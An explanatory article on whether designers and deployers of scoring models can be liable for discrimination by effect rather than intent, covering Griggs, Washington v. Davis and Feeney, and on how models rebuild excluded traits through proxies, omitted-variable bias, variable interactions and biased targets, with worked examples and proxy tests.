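# Can a model's designer be liable for discrimination it did not intend? Intent and effect in automated classification

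## What is the difference between discriminating by intent and by effect?

Lenders, employers and insurers use statistical models to decide whom to accept. The people who build these models usually keep race and sex out of the data, but the results can still differ sharply between groups. Suppose a mortgage lender scores applicants with a model that uses income, debts, payment history, ZIP code and dozens of other variables, but never race. Over a year, the lender turns down 15 per cent of its white applicants and 35 per cent of its Black applicants. These figures are invented, but such gaps exist. According to Rouzer (2026), as of 2023 lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. The source, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, is a press release from an advocacy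 group whose lawyers are suing over the federal credit rules.

If a rejected applicant sues a lender for discrimination, a judge looking at intent might ask whether anyone at the lender wanted fewer Black borrowers and chose the model's variables with that in mind. A judge looking at effect might ask how large the gap in approval rates is between Black and other applicants, whether the variables behind it help predict who repays, and whether the lender could have predicted repayment as well with a smaller gap. American law allows both inquiries, and the same model can pass one and fail the other.

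A protected class is a group that shares a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids people to base certain decisions. Swisher points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that the American civil rights statutes all have this structure, though their lists differ. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status. Everybody belongs to several protected classes, since "race", for example, covers white applicants as well as Black ones.

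A rule or variable is facially neutral if it does not mention a protected trait. A minimum credit score and a diploma requirement are both facially neutral. The lender's model is too, since race appears nowhere in it.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and a plaintiff who alleges it must prove intent. The intent need not be hostile. An employer who keeps women off night shifts for their own safety still treats them differently because they are women. The plaintiff can also prove intent without a confession. A Stanford AI Lab guide to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers takes an example from the federal enforcement agency's manual. An employer fires a Black employee charged with stealing company property, as its rules require, but has only suspended white employees on the same charge. A court can infer intent from the difference.

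Disparate impact is unjustified disproportionate harm to a protected class from a neutral practice, and courts have traditionally not required intent. Because the harm must be unjustified, a gap in outcomes only opens the inquiry, and the defendant can still win by showing a good enough reason for the practice.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The idea that a discriminatory effect could be enough for liability entered American law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four all-white "operating" departments.

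In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school education for most jobs outside the Labor Department. When it gave up open segregation in 1965, it extended that requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to also pass two commercial aptitude tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. Existing employees without a diploma could later transfer by passing both tests. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests alone would have screened out about half of all graduates.

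None of these requirements mentioned race. But in the North Carolina census of 1960, 34 per cent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. In a separate case, the federal employment agency had found that 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a battery that included the same two tests. The Court attributed the difference to the plaintiffs' inferior education in segregated schools.

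Although the timing looks suspicious, the lower courts found no intention to discriminate in the new requirements, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. It noted in the company's favour that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Court still ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", and that good intent does not make a requirement lawful if it holds back a minority and has nothing to do with ability to do the job.

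Duke Power lost on that last condition. It had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and a vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. But white employees who had joined the operating departments before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions. The Court held that an employer must show that a requirement relates to the job, and Duke Power had no evidence that its requirements did. If the tests had identified better coal handlers, the company could have kept them despite the racial gap in results. Burger wrote that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their origins.

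The lender's position closely resembles Duke Power's. A ZIP code or a payment history can reflect past segregation, as a diploma did in 1965. The lender is better placed in one respect, because designers normally fit credit models to records of who repaid, which is the kind of evidence Duke Power never gathered.

### Purpose under the Constitution

For a few years, several federal courts assumed that the same rule governed constitutional claims, until the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that assumption in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Recruits to the Washington, D.C., police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test. Black candidates failed it about four times as often as white candidates. Two rejected Black applicants challenged the test under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the federal government to provide equal protection of the laws, as the Fourteenth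 requires of the states. They could not easily rely on Title VII, which did not yet cover federal employees when the suit began.

The appeals court applied *Griggs* and found for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act does not violate equal protection "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact"; the challenger must trace the impact to a discriminatory purpose. The Court reasoned in part that a rule against unequal effects would put a whole range of taxes, licensing rules and welfare schemes in doubt, because they often weigh more heavily on the poor, and therefore on the average Black citizen. It thought legislatures should decide whether to extend such a rule beyond the areas where statutes had already created it.

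Effects can still be evidence of intent. A court may infer a discriminatory purpose from all the facts together, including the fact that a law burdens one race more than another, and sometimes a disparity is so extreme that only race can explain it. The Court did not draw that inference about Test 21, because the police had tried to recruit Black officers, who made up 44 per cent of new recruits since August 1969, and the test was related to the training course. The Court added that this relation would also have satisfied standards like those of Title VII. So although *Davis* states clearly that the two rules differ, it is a poor example of them leading to different results.

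*Davis* left open what "purpose" means when officials know what effect a rule will have. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Over 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, had the second-highest score in an examination for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later, she had the third-highest score on another test but was ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower scores.

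The legislature clearly knew this. Feeney argued that the Court should presume, as other areas of law do, that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The Court refused. It held that discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences: the decision-maker must have chosen the course at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on the group. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans and accepted that women would be disadvantaged. In a footnote, the Court conceded that such an inevitable effect supports a strong inference that it was desired, but held that the law's history defeated the inference. The preference had begun as help for ageing Civil War veterans. It also disadvantaged many men, about 1.9 million compared with nearly 3 million women by Justice Stevens's count.

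Justice Marshall, dissenting with Justice Brennan, thought this was far too lenient on the state. He argued that a legislature that wants to help one group may also want to hold another back, and that there is seldom reliable evidence of what legislators privately wanted. He would have required the state to prove that sex played no part in its choice once the foreseeable effect was so lopsided. He also noted that other states gave veterans a few extra points instead of absolute priority, and that until 1971 Massachusetts had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which were mostly low-grade clerical posts.

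The majority's test is lenient towards a model's designer. Suppose the lender's chief modeller discovers that ZIP code drives much of the gap in rejections, but keeps it because it improves the forecasts. Under *Feeney*, the modeller has acted in spite of the effect. Another modeller who keeps ZIP code in order to have fewer Black borrowers has acted because of the effect, even if the two models are identical.

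Swisher calls these tests "essentially useless" for algorithms because statistical optimisation has no intent. This conclusion seems hasty, since the Massachusetts ranking formula had no intent either, and the Court looked instead at the legislators who had adopted it. Courts can examine the people who choose a model's data and target in the same way. Swisher grants that these people may intend to discriminate, but they can nearly always point to accuracy as their reason, which is a problem for plaintiffs.

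### Which laws reach effects

Whether the lender in the example can be liable for effects alone therefore depends on which law the applicant invokes and whom that law covers. The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, so a private bank cannot violate it, though a city housing office using the same model could. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers bodies that receive federal money, such as hospitals and universities. Section 1981, enacted in the years after the Civil War, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. In the table, "effect" means an unjustified effect.

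| Law | Whom it covers | What a plaintiff has had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers | Effect is enough, since *Griggs* (1971); Congress wrote the claim into the statute in 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, home lenders | Effect is enough; the Supreme Court agreed in 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders of all kinds | Effect was enough under federal rules until 21 July 2026; the current rules recognise intent only |
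| Equal Protection Clause | Governments | Intent, since *Davis* (1976) |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Intent, in suits by private persons, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |
| Section 1981 | Parties to contracts, public or private | Intent, since *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982) |

Of the three laws in the upper half of the table, the credit statute and Section 1981 apply to both home and car loans, while the housing statute covers home loans but not car loans. Section 1981 applies because loans are contracts, but it requires intent, so a car lender's exposure to claims based on effect depended on the credit statute. That exposure changed in the summer of 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal credit rules, removed what those rules called the "effects test". One challenge to the change is before a federal court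 in Washington, with written arguments due to run into January 2027, as Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Rouzer announced a second challenge, in Massachusetts, in October.

The upper half of the table is more widely disputed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever they could. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's in-house legal advisers, goes further and concludes that Title VII reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It reflects a worry that employers who fear statistical disparities will start deciding by race to avoid them. On this reading Duke Power might well have won its case, because an effect would count only as evidence of intent, which is roughly its role under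 the Constitution since *Davis*.

Courts do not have to follow the opinion. In *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for a civil rights coalition, Bains argues that liability for discriminatory effects remains the law whatever the administration does, and looks to states and private plaintiffs to enforce it. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

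British and European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is worse treatment because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, which is an unjustified disadvantage caused by a neutral rule. These terms only roughly match the American ones, because direct discrimination does not require a discriminatory motive.

### Designer and deployer

So far the lender has been the only defendant, but a model's designer and its deployer are often separate parties. The designer chooses the model's data, its target (the outcome it predicts), its variables and its mathematical form. The deployer uses the model to make decisions about people. A large bank may be both, while a small one may buy its scores from a vendor and know little about what goes into them.

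Employers were using tests designed by others before machine learning. Duke Power used aptitude tests it did not write, and the plaintiffs sued the company, not the tests' publisher. The police department used Test 21, which the federal Civil Service Commission had developed, and the plaintiffs in that case sued officials of both bodies.

In the best-known current case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, the company that designed the screening software used by employers he applied to. Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through these employers and was rejected every time, sometimes by e-mail at two in the morning. According to Swisher, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but the claims based on effect are still pending.

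## How does a model sort people by a trait it was never given?

A designer or deployer sued by a rejected applicant will probably reply that the model never received anyone's race. Computer scientists call leaving race out "fairness through unawareness". It guarantees that two applicants who match on every variable in the model get the same score, whatever their race. But applicants of different races differ, on average, on those variables, and a model can turn the differences into a sharp separation between groups without anyone planning it.

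### Redundant encoding

A first name on a CV usually reveals the applicant's sex, so deleting the column marked "sex" removes very little information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls the information left in other variables a redundant encoding of the trait. The encoding can be a single variable, such as a name, or many variables combined, such as a person's browsing history. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a bank using postcodes that correlate with racial origin. Some encodings are only partial. The length of a credit history partly reveals age, because a 25-year-old can't have a thirty-year history, but a person of any age can have a short one.

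How much a variable reveals about a trait depends on the population. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) applied the same rule for predicting loan defaults to simulated applicants from two parts of the Boston area. The predicted risks of the racial groups were very similar in the more rural part but quite different in Suffolk County, which is more urban. A designer who tests a model on one set of applicants may therefore see no gap between groups, while a deployer in another city gets a large one.

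A redundant encoding does no harm by itself. A model fitted to repayment records gives weight to a variable if it helps predict repayment, and a first name could reveal sex perfectly without predicting repayment at all. The model will usually separate men from women only if their repayment records also differ.

### Omitted-variable bias

Let Y be the outcome, such as default on a loan. Let X be a variable in the model and A the protected trait, equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that

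Y = bX + cA + noise.

Here b is the difference that X makes among people with the same trait, and c is the difference between the groups among people with the same X. A large c may reflect savings, family wealth or anything else that differs between the groups and is missing from the data, so it need not mean that the trait causes defaults.

If the designer leaves A out and fits a straight line to X alone, the slope of the line is Cov(X,Y)/Var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Now substitute the equation for Y. The term bX contributes b, the term cA contributes c·Cov(X,A)/Var(X), and the noise contributes nothing in a large sample, provided it is unrelated to X. The weight on X therefore tends to

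b + c·Cov(X,A)/Var(X).

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. X has absorbed part of the effect of A.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives an example from credit, where American law protects marital status. Divorce is associated with higher credit risk. A bank that leaves marital status out of its model may find that a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts predict default, because both are signs of divorce. If the bank adds marital status to the model, those two facts no longer help it predict default.

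In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 borrowers are divorced. Half of the divorced borrowers have recently changed their surname, as have 40 of the other 800. Divorce adds 10 percentage points to the risk of default and a new surname adds nothing, so c is 10 and b is 0. Among the 140 people with a new surname, 71 per cent are divorced, compared with 12 per cent of the other 860. When X is a yes/no variable, Cov(X,A)/Var(X) is the difference between these two shares, about 0.6, so the model adds about 6 points to the predicted risk of anyone with a new surname. It therefore overstates the risk for the 40 who are not divorced (newlyweds, perhaps) and understates it for divorced borrowers who kept their names.

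If c is zero, the bias disappears, however closely X tracks the trait. If b is not zero, the weight on X combines two effects. For example, a ZIP code might predict default partly because house prices are falling there and partly because of who lives there, and the finished model doesn't show how much each contributes. To separate them, a designer has to include the trait while fitting the weights. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes a method of this kind by the economists Pope and Sydnor, a correction of the kind discussed later.

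### A badly chosen target

The problem can also lie in what the model is built to predict. Designers often cannot observe the quality they care about and have to choose a substitute. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that uses a model to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average and so are late more often, the model will rate them lower, even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

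Past human decisions are another risky target, because a model that imitates them copies their bias. The usual example is a British medical school that automated its admissions in the 1980s, though its program was given the traits it discriminated on. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, the employee who wrote the program deliberately gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants to match the selectors' choices.

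A better example comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments. They used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

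At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These differences arose because the software was designed to predict the next year's medical costs. It did so about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, among them poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

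Adding race to the inputs would probably have changed little, since the cost forecasts were already about right for both groups, so omitted-variable bias does not explain this result. A simple comparison of selection rates would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile but only about 12 per cent of the whole sample, so the software seemed, if anything, to favour them. The researchers found the bias because they had a separate measure of health. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share above the line to 46.5 per cent.

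The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. Among the patients each model ranked highest, the Black share was 14.1 per cent when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat less accurate at forecasting spending, since its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model. That difference might not matter to a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients.

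Nothing suggests that the designers wanted this outcome. Cost was the usual target in the industry, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it a reasonable choice. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the manufacturer was Optum, which thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

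New York's financial and health regulators wrote to its parent company, UnitedHealth, in October 2019. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" and told the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. They also objected that relying on past spending favours white patients, who have had better access to care, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports. This was the regulators' reading of the law, and no court had ruled on it.

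### Interaction terms

Designers know that a single variable can reveal a trait, and many check for this. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites research on lenders that keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables" and look for any that correlate highly with a protected trait. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* describes a stricter procedure that tests variables one by one and drops any that have a statistically significant correlation with the trait. Both checks can miss a trait that is revealed only by a combination of variables.

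Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The lender knows whether each applicant rents and whether each has a car loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents, no car loan | 225 | 25 |
| Car loan, does not rent | 225 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 225 |
| Neither | 25 | 225 |

Half of each group rents and half of each group has a car loan, so checking each feature separately shows no correlation with the group. But 450 of the 500 members of group A have exactly one of the two features, compared with 50 of the 500 in group B. Guessing "A" for these people and "B" for the rest is right 90 per cent of the time, and the correlation between having exactly one feature and belonging to group A is 0.8. A lender that rejects applicants with exactly one feature therefore rejects 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B.

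Engineers call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) shows that, in the pattern's pure form, each variable alone provides zero bits of information about the answer, while the two together provide one bit, which is enough to settle a yes/no question.

Omitted-variable bias can lead a lender's model to reject people on such a combination. Suppose that 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B default, for reasons missing from the data, and that within each group renting and car loans make no difference to the default rate. Renters and non-renters then both default at a rate of 15 per cent, as do people with and without car loans. But applicants with exactly one of the two features default at a rate of 19 per cent, and the rest at 11 per cent. This 8-point gap follows from the earlier formula, since c is 10 points and the "exactly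 one" variable picks up 0.8 of it.

An ordinary regression, which gives each variable its own weight and adds up the results, cannot use this pattern. It gives both features a weight of zero. To capture the pattern, someone has to write in an interaction term, in this case the product of the two features, which equals 1 only for people who have both. The regression then becomes, in percentage points,

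risk = 11 + 8·(rents) + 8·(car loan) − 16·(rents × car loan).

The product is there for anyone to see, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask the modeller why.

A decision tree can find an interaction between two features without being told to look for it. It divides applicants by one feature and then divides each branch by the other, so it can treat a car loan as a bad sign among homeowners and a good sign among renters. A neural network can form similar combinations in its inner layers. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, notes that deep learning extracts its own features, whereas older methods relied on people to select them. The designer of such a model chooses a type that can find interactions, but does not choose which ones it finds and may never learn that they exist.

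The usual diagnostic reports may not help. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) looked at how XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, handles the XOR pattern, in which two features predict the outcome together but neither is any use alone. The program's importance scores assigned all the importance to one feature and none to the other. This is probably because the first split improves nothing, so the program attributes the whole improvement to the feature used in the second.

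Patterns as perfectly balanced as this one are probably rare in real data. More often, several variables each carry a little information about the trait, and the model adds them up, with no interaction needed. If ten variables are unrelated to one another and each has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, their simple sum has a correlation of 0.63. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) uses one of several competing definitions, under which a proxy is a part of a model that is both closely related to the trait and influential on the result. The paper shows that a weighted mixture of two inputs can meet both conditions when neither input does alone.

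*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports that Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables in federal mortgage records, and that together those variables predicted race better than ZIP code did. A lender that removes ZIP code because it reveals race may therefore keep other variables that together predict race better.

Combinations of variables can also pick out small groups. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that discovers that 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. The company in their example uses this group to disguise deliberate discrimination. But a decision tree could pick out the same group without anyone intending it, if its members had defaulted more often in the past. Checking every such combination in advance is a large task, since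 fifty variables form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, even before counting the different ways to divide ages or incomes.

Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, offers a better check on single variables. It finds the value or range of values that reveals the most about group membership. Suppose 20 of the 500 people in group A have a rare feature and nobody in group B does. The feature's correlation with the group is only about 0.14, but everyone who has it belongs to group A, and a tree can split on it. Sharma's test can catch this. It would still pass both features in the table above, because half of all renters and half of all people with car loans belong to group A. Sharma presents it only as a test for single features.

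### When the trait itself interacts with another variable

A different problem arises when a feature interacts with the protected trait itself, rather than with another ordinary variable as in the example of renting and car loans. The same feature then predicts differently in each group. If Y is the outcome, X is the feature and A is the protected trait, coded 0 or 1, then Y = bX + d(X × A) + noise. The right weight on X is b for the group with A = 0 and b + d for the group with A = 1.

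A low credit score may partly reflect where someone borrowed. Gillis and Spiess explain that rating agencies may concentrate on credit from mainstream banks and view credit from other finance companies less favourably. If minority borrowers use those other companies more often, a well-fitted model would give their scores less weight, but it can do so only if it has data on who belongs to a minority. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines a related difference, in how precisely credit scores measure risk in different groups, and how much lending disparities would shrink if scores for disadvantaged groups were more precise.

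A model without the trait has to use the same weight for everyone's credit score. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants with an average score default in both groups, and that a score 100 points lower adds 8 percentage points to the default rate in group B but only 2 in group A. If the groups are equally large and their scores are similarly spread, the model will add 5 points for everyone. Members of group A who score 100 points below average will then seem 3 percentage points riskier than they are. This harm occurs because the model lacks information about the group, whereas in the table of renters and car loans it occurred because the model reconstructed the group. Adding race could narrow the gap between predicted and actual risk, but it would also mean treating applicants differently by race, a conflict discussed under corrections.

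### What leaving out race achieves

Gillis and Spiess also used their simulation to test how excluding race from a model affects its predictions. They started with records of mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The records include applicants' race but not whether they repaid, so the researchers simulated the defaults. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 simulated clients with about fifty variables each, then used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 new clients. With race in the model, the predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic clients. Removing race changed these differences little. When the researchers also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the differences shrank but remained.

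The gap remained in the simulation because the groups differed in characteristics that predicted default. Gillis and Spiess designed the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default, so c was zero in the earlier formula and the other variables had no such effect to absorb. The simulation therefore does not quite show that the forest rebuilt race from the remaining variables. It is good evidence that a lender cannot count on equal predictions after deleting race and its closest correlates, but it is little help in estimating how much of a real lender's gap comes from reconstructing race. Gillis and Spiess warn against treating their figures as real-world observations.

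In their other experiment, they drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted a lasso regression to each. A lasso keeps only some of the available variables. A few variables appeared consistently, but otherwise the selection changed from sample to sample with little pattern, while the predictions for each racial group stayed much the same in the samples they compared. Whether a variable such as education appears in the finished model can be close to random, which should worry a plaintiff who has to name the variable that caused a disparity.

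Work on real mortgages suggests that reconstructing an excluded trait may matter less than the literature on proxies implies. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) considers two reasons why machine learning might affect racial groups differently from older statistical methods. One is "triangulation", in which the model works out the excluded trait from other data. The other is flexibility. A simple regression might assume that risk falls steadily as income rises, while a more flexible model might find that it jumps below a certain income. If Black applicants are more likely than white applicants to earn less than that, their predicted risk rises on average, even though the model does not use income to infer race. In a VoxEU column, the researchers report that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. These effects were strongest in interest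 rates, while machine learning helped disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to lend.

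## When does a correlated variable count as a proxy?

Almost every fact about a person correlates with some protected trait. Height correlates with sex, taste in music with age, and surname with national origin. If any correlation made a variable a proxy, designers could hardly build a model without one. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of the definitions in use, warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor who is free to choose the population and the measure of correlation can label many variables as proxies.

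Even a strong correlation may not make a variable a proxy. Suppose a doctor uses a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia to predict who will develop the disease. The variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race. But the doctor relies on the result because it reveals the disease, and Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race. A good definition should distinguish the doctor's use of the test from the bank's use of a changed surname to predict default.

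### Strength of association

The simplest definitions consider only how well a variable reveals the trait, which Tschantz calls its capacity. One measure of this is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a decision D and a trait A it is

I(D;A) = Σ p(d,a) · log₂[ p(d,a) / (p(d)·p(a)) ].

The sum runs over every combination of decision and group. p(d,a) is the share of people with that combination, and p(d)·p(a) is the share we would expect if decision and group were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. With two equally large groups, the maximum is 1 bit.

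Take the earlier lender that rejects applicants with exactly one of two features, renting and a car loan. It rejects 450 of the 500 people in group A and 50 of the 500 in group B, so the four shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the expected share is 0.25 each time. Then

I = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

Swisher wants lawmakers to put this measure into civil rights law. Courts would presume that a system discriminates by proxy if its decisions carried more than a set amount of information about a protected trait, and the deployer would have to justify the system. Swisher suggests 0.1 bits as a possible ceiling. Since the measure applies to the decisions, a plaintiff would not have to work out which variables caused the problem. The lender above would be far over the ceiling, although neither feature looks suspicious by itself.

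The suggested ceiling is surprisingly high, though. Swisher compares it to the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The mortgage lender discussed earlier, which turns down 15 per cent of its white applicants and 35 per cent of its Black applicants, approves Black applicants at 76 per cent of the white rate, which is below four-fifths. But if the two groups are equally large, its decisions carry only 0.04 bits of information about race, which is under the ceiling. An employer that recommended 65 per cent of white applicants and 35 per cent of Black applicants would also be under it, at 0.07 bits.

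Lawmakers could choose a lower number, and Swisher concedes that any number will be somewhat arbitrary. But a lower ceiling would not help with the doctor's genetic test, because mutual information does not show why a decision and a trait are associated or which group the decisions favour. Swisher's test measures a disparity in a new way, but it does not show whether the model relies on a proxy.

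Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when a variable reveals a lot about a small group. Suppose 20 of 500 female job applicants went to a women's college and none of the 500 male applicants did. Attendance provides only 0.02 bits of information about sex, although it identifies those 20 applicants as women with certainty. Sharma's check for the most revealing value of a variable would catch this.

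That check also needs a threshold, and a fixed percentage would be unfair to small groups. If two groups are equally large and 95 per cent of the applicants with a certain value belong to one of them, the value is 19 times as common in that group as in the other. If the group makes up only 3 per cent of applicants, the value has to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside it to reach the same 95 per cent. Sharma therefore uses the same ratio for every group and lets the percentage vary, but leaves the choice of ratio to the lender. Research that Sharma cites found "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators.

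### The source of the predictive power

A different approach is to look at why the variable is useful. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) classifies a neutral practice that harms a protected class as proxy discrimination if the practice's usefulness comes "at least in part" from its link to the class.

They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why the model charges them more. Membership is then a proxy for genetic risk, but probably not for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers. Membership would probably stop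 predicting claims if the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model. Adding race instead would leave membership as predictive as before, provided that variables such as income and access to health care explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

Under this definition, the doctor's genetic test is also not a proxy for race, which seems sensible, since adding race to the model would not make the test any less useful.

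A firm can meet the definition on purpose or unwittingly. Prince and Schwarcz's example of the deliberate kind is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black areas as a covert way of refusing Black customers. If a forbidden trait contains information about the outcome that no permitted variable captures more directly, they think it "virtually inevitable" that a model trained without the trait will rely on substitutes for it, even if the firm doesn't intend it.

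An auditor can test whether a variable acts as a proxy for the trait by fitting a regression twice, first without the trait and then with it, and checking whether the variable's weight changes. This coefficient-shift check measures the omitted-variable bias described earlier. The change equals the part of the variable's original weight that came from its correlation with the trait.

Suppose a lender has 500 Black and 500 white applicants, and 160 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white applicants live in one ZIP code. Falling house prices there add 3 percentage points to the risk of default. Black applicants' risk is 8 points higher than that of white applicants from the same area, because of differences in savings that are missing from the data. Residents of the ZIP code are 80 per cent Black, compared with 42.5 per cent of the other applicants, a difference of 0.375. The weight on the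 ZIP code is therefore 3 + 8 × 0.375 = 6 points if the regression omits race, and 3 points if it includes race.

Half of the ZIP code's predictive power therefore comes from its link to race, which makes it a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Under the U.S. Federal Reserve's narrower definition, as Sharma describes it, a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* through its association with the group. The ZIP code does not meet that definition, because its predictive power also comes from house prices. Many real variables probably also predict outcomes partly through group membership and partly through other factors, so a lender's liability could depend on whether a court requires all of a variable's predictive power to come from its link to the group, or only some of it.

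"In part" needs a lower limit. Without one, a variable would count as a proxy even if race accounted for only 1 per cent of its weight. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) use a minimum shift of 10 per cent, which they describe as a researcher's judgment. They applied the check to car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, in 923 ZIP codes. In place of the driver's race, they recorded whether at least half of a ZIP code's residents were non-white.

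The usual formula treats the two regressions as independent, but both are fitted to the same prices, so their errors are correlated and the formula overstates the uncertainty about the shift. Using it, Huang and Hooker flagged none of the insurers. With a corrected formula, they found a statistically significant shift at all 34 and flagged the 16 where it was above the 10 per cent minimum. They present this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about any one company. But it is worrying that a technical choice few judges would notice can change the result so much.

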